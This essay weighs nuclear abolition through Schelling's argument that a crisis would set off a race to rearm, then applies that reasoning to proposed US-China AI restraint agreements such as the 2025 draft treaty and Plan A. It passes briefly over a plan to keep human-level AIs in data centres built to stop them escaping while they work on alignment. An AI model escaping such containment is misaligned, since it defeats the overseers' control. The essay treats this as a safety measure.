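Famine accounts for most of the difference between 600 million and 5 billion deaths. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, and *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* warns that this nuclear winter may kill more people than blast, radiation and fallout.

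Nobody knows the yearly chance of nuclear war to anything like this precision. The probability of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war is 85 percent if the yearly chance is 1 in 500, and 98 percent if it is 1 in 4,200. The past eighty years therefore hardly help to decide between these rates, which may give opposite answers. Even at 1 in 100, the probability is 45 percent, so eighty years without a nuclear war would not be very surprising. According to the same article, assessments of the likelihood rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

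The sum also leaves out considerations on both sides. It treats the chance of nuclear war after abolition as zero, which makes abolition look better than it is. States would still know how to make the bomb, and a long war between great powers would give them strong reason to build it, as the Second World War did. On the other side, the sum counts 5 billion deaths as only about 83 times as bad as 60 million. Someone who cares about future generations, or about whether civilisation would recover, will think them much worse than that. The sum also leaves out the indirect wars that nuclear states seem to encourage, and does not account for who bears the risk. A farmer in Nigeria could starve after a war between Russia and the United States, although he benefits much less from the peace between them than a Russian or an American does.

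It also compares today's dangers with those of having no nuclear weapons, though governments could choose something in between. If a few hundred warheads deter as well as several thousand, as Waltz believed, smaller arsenals could keep the peace at a lower risk. If a war fought with them would kill 150 million people, the break-even chance would be 1 in 125, which is far easier to meet than 1 in 4,200. This supports deep cuts more than abolition, but it assumes that smaller arsenals would be no more likely to fail and that burning a few hundred cities would not cause the famine anyway.

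## Would a crisis at zero start a race to rearm?

Thomas Schelling thought nuclear war would remain a serious danger after abolition. He expected a serious crisis to set off a rearmament race, in which each former nuclear power would rush to rebuild for fear that a rival would finish first. His scenario is harder to dismiss than one in which a single bad actor hides a bomb, because it doesn't require anyone to want a nuclear war.

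### Schelling's argument

India insisted that its 1974 nuclear test was peaceful. Two years later, in an article called "Who Will Have the Bomb?", Schelling asked whether India now had the bomb. He thought what mattered to others was whether India had the people, laboratories and equipment to produce one, which is now usually called latent capability. Hardly anyone, he thought, cared whether a finished weapon lay in an Indian storeroom. He compared India to Switzerland, which he said did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today.

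Schelling built his 2009 essay on the same idea. He argued that "having the bomb" is a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce, how powerful, and how soon. Russia's schedule today starts with thousands of warheads on the first day. After abolition, it might show none for a month, two by the sixth week and twenty by the sixth month. Abolition lowers the early numbers, but the government could still build weapons later. The United States took about five years to invent and build its first two bombs. Schelling guessed that India, which has already made nuclear weapons, might need a few weeks or less.

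How quickly a state could rearm depends mostly on its access to plutonium or highly enriched uranium. CSIS's *Defining Disarmament* explains that producing these materials is slow and expensive, while machining them into weapon components is easy by comparison. A state with a secret stock could therefore skip the slow part. Schelling wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that anyone worried about radiation detectors could put it at the bottom of a well. He thought the only risk in hiding it was a whistle-blower.

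He then argued that a "responsible" government would make sure it had such material for a war or a crisis, and would at least have to assume that other responsible governments had done the same. The argument depends on this assumption. A defence minister may know that his own country has kept its word, but he cannot know that the others have, and he would be gambling with his country if he trusted them.

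If a major war broke out or looked likely, every government would expect the others to start rebuilding nuclear weapons, so it would start too. Schelling thought the first to finish might bomb its enemy's weapons plants and laboratories while it went on building, and demand surrender. It might instead threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy let in teams to find and wreck those sites, or it might strike at the enemy's leaders. He remarked that all of this would be "in the interest of self-defense".

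Schelling reminded people who hope that abolition would make major war impossible that there were no nuclear weapons in 1939, and that within six years one of the belligerents had invented, built and used them. He also asked whether any government would accept defeat in a war when it could still build a bomb.

In the world he described, spies would give top priority to locating rivals' rebuilding sites, armed forces would practise the rush to rebuild, and "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". He overstates this a little, because a state would struggle to hide rehearsals frequent enough to keep its rebuilding plan ready for immediate use, and a treaty could forbid them. Without rehearsals, rebuilding would be slower. But the basic worry remains, because a few governments with hidden material and some retired engineers would be enough to justify it.

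Schelling had been working towards this since the start of his career in strategy. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) described a new approach to arms control, which took deterrence as the basis of security and tried to improve it. Two years later, when Washington and Moscow were both proposing general and complete disarmament, his *Foreign Affairs* article "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" applied the idea to a world with no weapons. He pointed out that almost none of the munitions American forces fired in the Second World War existed in September 1939. Being nearly disarmed had slowed the United States down but had not kept it out of the war.

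In 1962 he treated rearmament mainly as a design problem, asking how to arrange disarmament so that no state would gain by rearming first. By 2009 he sounded much less hopeful, though he put much of his case as questions and said he hoped they had favourable answers. He complained that strategists had spent half a century studying whether deterrence was stable, and almost no time on whether a world without nuclear weapons would be.

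### Cheating

Waltz asserted in 2010, without analysis, that if world leaders blundered into an agreement to go to zero, a sensible nuclear state would "cheat". Warheads are small and light enough to move in a van or a small boat. He thought that because some states might cheat, all would have a strong incentive to do so, and that when one of them eventually felt its existence threatened there would be "a mad scramble to rearm". In support, he quoted Schelling's 1962 article: "Short of universal brain surgery, nothing can erase the memory of weapons".

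Inspectors could not easily rule out cheating. "The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited", a 2008 paper by the American political scientist Charles Glaser, describes the difficulties. Schelling named it as one of the few exceptions to the general silence. Glaser relied on an estimate by the physicist Steve Fetter that states cannot account for about 5 percent of the fissile material they have made. For the United States or Russia in the mid-1990s, that was enough for about 5,000 weapons; for Britain, France or China, about 100; and for Israel or India, about 5. These figures reflect uncertainty in each state's own records, and rivals would know less.

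With the government's help, inspectors in South Africa took two years, from 1991 to 1993, to satisfy themselves that its declaration was complete, though the country had made only six bombs. A Russian declaration would cover tens of thousands, many of them built before anyone in the Kremlin expected to have to explain the records to foreigners.

The best precedent for deliberate cheating is the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, and then greatly expanded its effort to make them. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of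 the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

This supports Waltz on the main point. A great power signed a complete ban, broke it on an industrial scale and got away with it for well over a decade. The motive also fits his argument. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in December 1991 and found nothing going on.

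But the convention had no inspectors. If a visit could change Alibek's mind in 1991, visits in the 1970s might have changed other minds, so the case is at least as good an argument for inspections as it is against bans. Moscow also gained very little from cheating, because it could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having. The United States did not rebuild its own germ arsenal when the truth came out. Abolitionists can take some comfort from this, but not much, because a secret stock of twenty nuclear bombs would matter far more than a secret stock of anthrax. A defector exposed the programme, which was the one danger Schelling thought a cheating government would face, but only after about sixteen years.

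### The race as a game

A simple game shows when fear alone is enough to start a race to rearm. Two former nuclear powers are in a crisis, and each must decide whether to refrain or rebuild without knowing what the other has decided. If both refrain, each gets a payoff of 4. If both rebuild, each gets 1, since the race is expensive and dangerous but leaves neither helpless. A state that refrains while the other rebuilds gets 0, because it is at its rival's mercy. The remaining payoff is the one for rebuilding alone.

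| | Rival refrains | Rival rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 4 | 0 |
| Rebuild | the prize | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival refrains. Refraining is worth 4*p* on average. Rebuilding is worth the prize times *p*, plus 1 times (1 − *p*). Refraining is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/(5 − the prize).

| Prize for rebuilding alone | Refraining is best if the rival is at least this likely to refrain |
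|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 3.8 | 83% |
| 5 | never |

When the prize is 5, each state rebuilds whatever it expects of the other, and zero cannot last. When the prize is below 4, both states would rather refrain, but only if each is confident enough that the other will. Suppose the prize is 3.8 and in quiet years each state thinks the other is 95 percent likely to refrain. Both leave their old plants alone. Then a border war starts, a satellite photographs lorries at a disused weapons plant, and the estimate drops to 70 percent. That is below 83 percent, so both rebuild, and each ends up with 1 when it could have had 4. At a prize of 3 the same photograph would have changed nothing. Schelling's forecast therefore depends heavily on how large the prize is. (The table also fits other agreements that a party can quietly abandon, such as a pause in AI development, though with different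 numbers.)

A state's advantage from cheating depends on how long it is the only one with the bomb. Suppose both states need eight weeks to make a first bomb and can then make two a week. If inspectors discover the breakout after one week and the rival starts at once, the cheating state has a one-week lead and two or three bombs by the end of it. If inspectors take six weeks, the lead is six weeks and the cheating state has about a dozen bombs by the end. Faster production would give it more bombs in the same time.

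Fast rebuilding also shortens the response window, the time a state has to act on a rival's breakout before the rival's lead becomes decisive. If the first bomb takes eight weeks and detection takes six, other governments have two weeks to protest, impose sanctions, bomb the plant or start building their own weapons. If the cheating state had no hidden material and needed a year to enrich uranium, the same six-week delay would leave those governments more than ten months.

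Glaser's conditions for a stable zero follow the same logic. States would need to be able to rebuild at the same slow rate and to detect a breakout quickly. Their rebuilding sites would have to survive an attack, so that a state that fell behind could still eventually retaliate. He thought this would be exceedingly difficult to arrange. Governments would have to coordinate their civilian nuclear industries, open every relevant site to unlimited inspection, and limit the conventional forces that could destroy one another's rebuilding sites.

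In the table, both states choose at the same moment, so it leaves out how unequal rebuilding speeds make matters worse. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, a state that expects to rebuild more slowly than its rival has reason to start earlier in a crisis, and whichever state finishes first has reason to use its bombs before the other finishes.

War also changes the numbers. A state that is losing a conventional war gets something close to 1, instead of 4, when both sides refrain, so it does best to rebuild no matter how likely its enemy is to refrain. This is why Schelling worried more about war than about peacetime cheating. Better inspections do not help, since a state facing conquest may not mind being caught.

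Small arsenals have the opposite effect. If each state kept a few hundred warheads that would survive a first strike, a state that refrained while its rival built more could still retaliate. Replacing the 0 with a 3 makes refraining the better choice for any prize below 4, however suspicious the two states are. That is roughly why Glaser preferred very low numbers to zero. For the United States, he had in mind between many tens and a couple of hundred warheads. However, Reppy and Kelleher (2017), drawing on the physicist George Lewis in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, note that once the largest arsenals fall below about 500 warheads, improving missile defences may put retaliation in doubt, which would again tempt states to build more.

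### Can the power to rebuild deter?

Jonathan Schell, who had argued for abolition since the early 1980s, agreed with Schelling that nobody can forget how to build the bomb, but drew the opposite conclusion. In The Nation's *Reaching Zero*, he wrote that deterrence does not disappear at zero, because a government that breaks the ban has to expect others to respond in kind. He saw "a smooth continuity all the way to zero", with no break between a few hundred warheads and none. He did not want elaborate plans for rearmament, because he thought the conventional forces of the rest of the world "would surely suffice" against a government that cheated.

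Schell had already proposed this idea in *The Abolition* in 1984, long before his 2010 article, and strategists have called it "weaponless deterrence" and "virtual nuclear arsenals". Christopher Ford, a former Bush administration official, preferred "countervailing reconstitution", which he explained in the Hudson Institute talk *weapons reconstitution and strategic stability*. He said that potential weapons may serve some of the same purposes as existing ones. Schelling also wrote that deterrence at zero could consist of making it known that any rearmament would be promptly matched, and he wondered whether former nuclear powers would advertise how fast they could rebuild. But he added that matching might mean hurrying to get a weapon to use on the enemy's nuclear plants.

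Schell's "smooth continuity" breaks down between two hundred warheads on submarines and none, because that step replaces a deterrent that survives attack with one that invites it. States can hide missile submarines in the Atlantic, but under a strict inspection system everyone would know where their weapons laboratories are. States could bury and scatter their rebuilding sites, as they once dispersed their missiles, but inspectors would then find it harder to tell a precaution from an attempt to rearm.

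Reppy and Kelleher cite Anne Harrington, a scholar of nuclear weapons, who argued that Iran was already using the prospect of a future bomb to deter an American invasion without having built one. That was a reasonable reading in 2017, but the American strikes of June 2025 count against it. The case doesn't settle the argument, because Russia and America at zero would be much better matched than Iran and the United States.

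The ability to rebuild also decays. In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Ford (2010) drew on the experience of the American weapons complex after the Cold War to list what a state with no bombs would have to maintain for decades: skilled people, delivery systems, and interest in a programme that made nothing. Even with bombs in stock, American engineers in the 2000s had to relearn how to make a classified material for an existing warhead, because the complex had kept few records and most of the people who knew the process had left. Losing this knowledge at the same pace on both sides is good for abolition, since slow rebuilding makes a head start less valuable, but if only one side loses it, the other is increasingly tempted to rearm.

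Ford concluded that potential weapons could help states make some further cuts, even if they could not make a world at zero stable. That seems right, because a factory that could produce another thousand warheads is a sensible substitute for a thousand spares, provided that the state keeps some survivable weapons to deter an attack on the factory.

### Bollfrass, Sagan and the agreed return

Alex Bollfrass, a researcher at the Stimson Center, replied to Schelling's essay within weeks in a two-part blog post. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) thought Schelling greatly overrated what a handful of bombs can do. He borrowed the point from Ward Wilson, who argued that destroying cities does not win wars. Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union took Richmond, but the American Civil War ended when the Confederate armies were surrounded and beaten. If the first state to finish five bombs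 could not defeat its enemy with them, it would gain little by finishing first, and few governments would race to do so.

This is the right place to attack Schelling's argument, because so much in the game depends on the prize. But Bollfrass tests whether five bombs could defeat an army, when the state holding them only has to persuade a government that keeping some disputed province isn't worth losing its capital, or persuade the neighbours to stay out. On Waltz's theory of deterrence, the mere possibility of such losses frightens leaders a great deal. Many abolitionists argue for deep cuts on the grounds that a few warheads are enough to deter an attack, so they cannot easily claim that a few warheads are useless for blackmail. They could reply with Waltz's point that defenders usually care more than attackers, but that point is weak where the territory is disputed.

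Bollfrass also believed that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to a bomb. Fetter's figures suggest otherwise, since Britain, France or China could lose track of enough for about 100 weapons. Finally, Bollfrass argued that great powers would agree to zero only after settling their main quarrels and setting up a system of swift conventional enforcement that went beyond the present Security Council. In such a world, he thought, a stable geopolitical arrangement would be "a given", and even in a crisis governments would weigh the consequences before rebuilding their arsenals.

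Glaser partly agrees about enforcement. In a world without nuclear weapons, a breakout would be so dangerous to everyone that states which now tolerate new nuclear powers might be willing to go to war to stop it. That would probably hold for a breakout by Pakistan or North Korea, but it is hard to see who would bomb Russia or the United States, the two countries that most worried Bollfrass.

Schelling referred readers to two other essays in the same issue of *Daedalus* for expert analysis of stability at zero. Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, called the danger of a rearmament race one of several "legitimate concerns" that abolitionists had to answer before they could make much progress. Part of his answer was to slow the race by having groups of states or an international organisation, rather than individual states, own the plants for enrichment and reprocessing,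 the two ways to make bomb material. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, had warned that otherwise another 20 or 30 states might become able to build weapons in a very short time. Sagan argued that states without nuclear weapons should accept such controls as their own duty under Article VI, because the nuclear powers would be unlikely to go to zero while so many others could overtake them.

The international ownership Sagan proposes would lengthen the response window for countries that have never had a bomb, since they would have to seize a plant openly before they could make any material. It would do much less about Russia and the United States, the countries most likely to win a race to rearm, because the fear there is of plutonium they made long ago.

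Schelling himself suggested a way to avoid such a race, though few people have taken it up. In a crisis, he wrote, the rivals "might, just might" agree to rearm together. Each would build a minimum deterrent, and the inspectors who had been verifying disarmament would now check that no one built more than that. Neither side would get a lead, so neither would have reason to strike first. Unlike the superpowers when they began building their arsenals in the 1940s, the rivals would already have inspectors in place.

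Judging by the game, such an agreement would have the drawback of making states quicker to rebuild. If the two sides could return safely to small arsenals, each might get 3 when both rebuild, instead of 1. A state would then refrain only if it thought its rival at least 75 percent likely to refrain, up from 50 percent. That may be acceptable, because rebuilding would lead to roughly the world of small arsenals that Glaser wanted in the first place.

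Protecting the new bombs from attack would be harder than counting them. By Schelling's own account, the United States needed a couple of decades to get its forces' vulnerability under control. It began serious work in 1957, and its measures included keeping bombers in the air, spacing missiles so that one warhead could not destroy two, and using submarines. Two states that rebuilt in a hurry would each have a few bombs, at sites that inspectors had just listed. Governments would have to work out how to protect the weapons long before a crisis, and perhaps keep some empty submarines, though this would be an unusual provision in a disarmament treaty.

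### Which days are being compared?

Sverre Lodgaard, the Norwegian who wrote the other essay Schelling recommended, argued in *Toward a nuclear-weapons-free world* (2009) that the assessment should include the advantages of a world without nuclear weapons. Otherwise, he warned, people will judge each step only by how it fits the existing system, and every obstacle will look decisive.

Schelling's essay compares zero in a crisis with deterrence in a calm period. He described zero during a major war, with governments racing to rebuild their weapons. He described deterrence as it stood in 2009, when he saw "no sign" of a nuclear arms race among the existing powers and little that could disturb the "quiet nuclear relations" of the recognised ones. That quiet did not last. A crisis at zero should be compared with a crisis under deterrence, such as October 1962 or the next war scare between Russia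 and NATO, when a missile could cross from one continent to the other in about half an hour. The Cuban crisis lasted thirteen days, so if it had happened at zero and the first bomb took a month to build, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have settled before either of them had one.

The scale of a nuclear war would also be different. If a rebuilt force of ten bombs would kill 5 million people and a war fought with today's arsenals would kill 600 million, nuclear use would have to be more than 120 times as likely at zero as it is today to kill more people on average. This comparison leaves out the conventional war around it and the possibility that the two sides would keep building and firing bombs for years. But the margin is large, and Schelling did not discuss it.

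He was also inconsistent about restraint. He counted about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons but did not use them, and he gave much of the credit to a "taboo" against their use. But he left the taboo out of his picture of a world without nuclear weapons, where the winner of the race to rearm promptly coerces or attacks. A treaty that banned the weapons everywhere would presumably strengthen the taboo. In his defence, none of the nuclear powers in those wars was close to being conquered, except perhaps Israel in 1973, so the taboo has hardly been tested in the kind of war he had in mind.

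Abolitionists make an equally selective comparison in their own favor. Bollfrass compared today's risk of catastrophic nuclear war with the risk in a future where America and Russia have already reconciled. Glaser's reply is hard to rebut. If relations between the great powers become good enough for zero to be safe, the danger of nuclear war among them will already be very small, and eliminating the last weapons will gain them little. Disarming might even worsen relations, because when a few hidden bombs could be decisive, leaders have to treat as possible threats the minor quarrels and unexplained buildings that they could ignore if they had survivable arsenals.

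Glaser's argument assumes that good relations would last if states kept their weapons, but the years since he wrote have shown that they may not. If relations fail, states at zero have weeks or months to repair them before they can rearm, while states with arsenals already have the bombs. This delay helps most if rebuilding is slow, and Schelling is right that nobody has shown how to keep it slow in a country that once made thousands of warheads and suspects its rival of keeping a few.

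## What would deep mutual AI restraint require?

Deep mutual AI restraint means an agreement between the leading AI powers to stop or sharply limit development of the most capable AI and to check each other's compliance. Its advocates fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They doubt that developers will learn in time how to give such a system aims compatible with human survival, a problem known as alignment. Schelling's rearmament race depends on what states keep after they disarm. An AI agreement would likewise leave both sides with some ability to resume development, and its terms would determine how much.

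Two proposals are detailed enough to test the nuclear arguments against. One would halt AI progress until alignment is solved, possibly for decades. The other would let AI improve under joint supervision but delay superintelligence until about 2040.

### The draft agreement of 2025

The stricter proposal came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a full treaty and gives precedents from arms control. The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its Executive Council, each with a veto. Other states would join, and the Council could add members. The treaty is meant to include every country because an American pause alone might last only six months before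 a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause with China perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

Training an AI model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations on data, and more operations generally produce a more capable model. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A company planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

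The upper limit on training is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but nobody could legally train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

Training on this scale takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and made in a few factories. Governments would have 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips and place it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would need about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards,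 and the Council could cap production.

The ban on research is the most intrusive part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, too few for its makers to have to report it. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips, while allowing work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of their jobs and offer whistle-blowers asylum. This is more feasible than it sounds, because the top companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But according to the draft's commentary, a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

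Inspection has a serious gap, because the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own territory. A member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, but the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The two countries would also watch each other with satellites and spies, and a veto would look suspicious, but that may not worry a government that is about to break out of the agreement.

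States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any state, member or not, worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its projects or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. (Some strategists propose relying on threats of sabotage without any such treaty.)

### Plan A

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, a story about the next fourteen years with technical supplements. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised its message as slowing superintelligence down so that the world is ready for it. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if Washington and Beijing had not acted. Scott Alexander, who wrote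 some of Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the story assumes the United States makes only good decisions but has other countries behave as they really would, including trying to cheat.

AI dominates the American election of 2028, and Washington adopts a new policy in 2029, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The plan's authors want that policy to be a deal with China. It then goes roughly like this:

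1. Each country declares its compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity it uses for AI, and all new training stops for a while.
2. The two governments trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use. The authors expect them to find 98.5 percent. The chips go into licensed data centres that the other side audits.
3. In the early 2030s the existing companies resume training, under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise together.
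4. Around 2035 they pause at the level of the top human experts and put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, inside data centres built to stop them escaping.
5. Around 2040, once everyone is confident that the AIs are aligned, governments hand them some powers, including control of nuclear missiles, and development of superintelligence resumes.

During the resumed training, companies must publish their methods. They do not publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a secret project could copy them and skip years of work. Requiring companies to publish methods is nearly the opposite of the 2025 draft's approach, which tries to stop new methods from appearing at all.

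The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add at most about 1 percent to the price of a new data centre.

Plan A is vaguer than the 2025 draft about who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how each government would see the other's computing but gives no procedure for making decisions. The omission matters because the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the ceiling. The 2025 draft at least has a rule that nothing changes unless both agree.

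Plan A calls a full shutdown "Plan S", and the 2025 draft comes close to it. Plan A treats the idea sympathetically but argues that a shutdown would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes its reasoning that treaties cannot last for ever, as the START treaties fell apart after thirty years. But thirty years is almost three times as long as Plan A itself would run, so the example supports a long pause better than Plan A suggests. Its other objection, that a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed, is harder to answer.

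### What each side would keep

| | The 2025 draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Kept in declared sites; the Council may cap production | Kept in audited sites, and greatly increased |
| Trained models | Kept in use; large-scale retraining banned | Kept in use; stronger ones trained up to a shared ceiling |
| Researchers | Barred from some subjects; interviewed and monitored | Free to continue, but in public |
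| Published methods | Still known; new research restricted | Still known; new ones published, though governments may ban their use |

The four parts of a state's latent AI capability last for different lengths of time. AI chips are out of date within a few years, whereas plutonium from the 1960s can still go into a bomb. A cap on chip production would therefore gradually shrink what a state could do if it broke the agreement. Methods do not expire, and inspectors could not be sure that a government had deleted every copy of a trained model, because a model is a computer file. Developers have already released many models for anyone to download.

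Breakout in AI means a dash, secret or open, to train forbidden systems before others can respond. A secret attempt would be slow. In a reply to readers of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* on the forum LessWrong, one of Plan A's authors estimated that a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. According to Alexander, the group thinks such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI faster and faster.

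A state that openly broke the agreement could move very quickly, because its chips are already installed. If sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, a data centre with 100,000 of them needs about three hours. A run a hundred times larger would take about twelve days. These figures only measure how soon a state could break the limits, because nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce anything decisive. Still, Schelling guessed that an experienced nuclear power might need weeks to build a bomb, and a government that expelled the inspectors from its data centres could be far over the training limit sooner than that.

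Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments scrapped the chips and the factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips because people want to use the AI that already exists, and relies instead on monitoring and the threat of enforcement.

Plan A makes an open breakout more dangerous as time passes. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, calculates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A defector could also start using every method that had been published and then banned.

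The proposed remedy is to make the compute easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each could quickly seize or wreck the other's if the deal failed. American chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from China, and vice versa. Davidson is sympathetic to the plan, but he doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres too. He leans instead towards starting by halting the growth of computing hardware and letting AI improve slowly through better software.

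### How restraint is meant to end

Nuclear zero is meant to be permanent, but most people who want to limit AI also want its benefits eventually, so they have to explain when the limits would be lifted. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research has had years of success, experts agree that its methods work, strong controls on misuse are in place, and a single, internationally monitored project exists to build the most advanced AI.

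Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear arms, warships, germ weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None of them lists conditions that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. They mainly provide for members that want to leave early. Finke then compared several possible conditions for relaxing AI limits. The main trade-off is between how accurately a condition reflects the danger and how easily it can be checked. Progress in safety research is the best guide to the danger, but governments could argue endlessly about whether there had been enough. A fixed date is easy to check, but it isn't tied to the danger, and companies that expect the limits to lapse could spend the preceding year preparing to race.

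Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This postpones the hardest question, which is reasonable when nobody can answer it yet. But it seems to let an impatient government get out of the agreement easily, by rejecting every proposed condition and then the extension.

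A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long, so members could stay ahead of an outsider that started building one. The 2025 draft requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. That would be much safer if the state complied, but a great power that has decided to race has little reason to disarm first. North Korea, which Scher and colleagues cite, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

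### Forgoing what nobody has built

Nuclear zero would require states to give up weapons they already hold and trust, while AI restraint would mainly require them to forgo systems that nobody has built. A French president who agreed to zero would scrap the submarines France has relied on for half a century. A Chinese or American leader who agreed to stop training larger models would give up a system whose capabilities are still uncertain and on which no country's second-strike capability depends. Scher and colleagues similarly write that the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains an existing threat, while their agreement would prevent one from existing.

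"Mainly" is necessary because restraint would require sacrifices from the start. The United States would give up its lead over China, which Finke put at about seven months and which may be shorter now. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. Companies would lose the profits they expected from the next generation. And if Plan A failed in the late 2030s, enforcing it would mean destroying data centres, and probably factories, that both economies had come to depend on.

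It is also harder to set a limit on something that does not exist. Inspectors can count warheads, but nobody knows how many computing operations it takes to produce superintelligence, so the draft sets its limit well below the level its authors expect to be dangerous. They also warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI coding agents spread rapidly in early 2026, so that point is closer now than when they wrote.

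### Where governments stand

No government has adopted either plan. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to halt AI development, and in July 2026 Finke described efforts towards an international agreement as still at a very early stage. The dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen concerns nuclear risks. According to Alexander, Plan A holds that China could plausibly accept a deal, because it has much the same worries about AI as the United States and, being behind, would also gain from an enforced tie. The United States would lose its lead in a tie, so it has less reason to accept. This is a problem for Plan A, which simply assumes that the United States will act wisely.

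In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban would bind Chinese companies. If Congress passed one without an agreement with Beijing, the United States would be pausing alone. The 2025 draft estimates that pausing alone might gain about six months.

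## Do the objections to a declared goal apply to AI restraint?

No government has made deep mutual AI restraint its official goal, so nobody can yet observe the effects of declaring it. The closest parallel to the four statesmen's article is an essay that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published on 12 September 2026. It asked companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. As in 2007, people paid attention mainly because of who was asking. Amodei asked for much less than a halt, but the reactions to his essay give some evidence on the objections that Brown, Deutch and the French government raised against declaring nuclear zero a goal.

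### Do AI developers follow the leader's example?

Brown and Deutch thought that a state seeking the bomb is concerned with its own security and largely ignores the American arsenal. AI developers watch the leader closely. A new American model can help Chinese developers almost at once, in a way that a new American warhead did not help Pakistan's bomb-makers, because they learn from it that something can be done and can use its answers to train their own model.

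*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) says that the Chinese company DeepSeek "almost certainly" used the outputs of Western models to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. The article offers no proof, and it says that an AI model largely wrote the part that makes this claim. But if the claim is right, followers move quickly partly by copying the leader, and a leader that stopped would slow them down. If followers can advance just as fast on their own, a leader that stopped would let them catch up.

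Suppose Chinese developers are three months behind and every American developer stops. At their usual speed, the Chinese catch up after three months, and after a year they are nine months ahead of where the Americans stopped. If they slow to half that speed without American models to learn from, they catch up after six months and are three months ahead after a year. In both cases, everyone gains time because the most capable AI has advanced by less than the twelve months of progress it would otherwise have made, but the United States has lost its lead.

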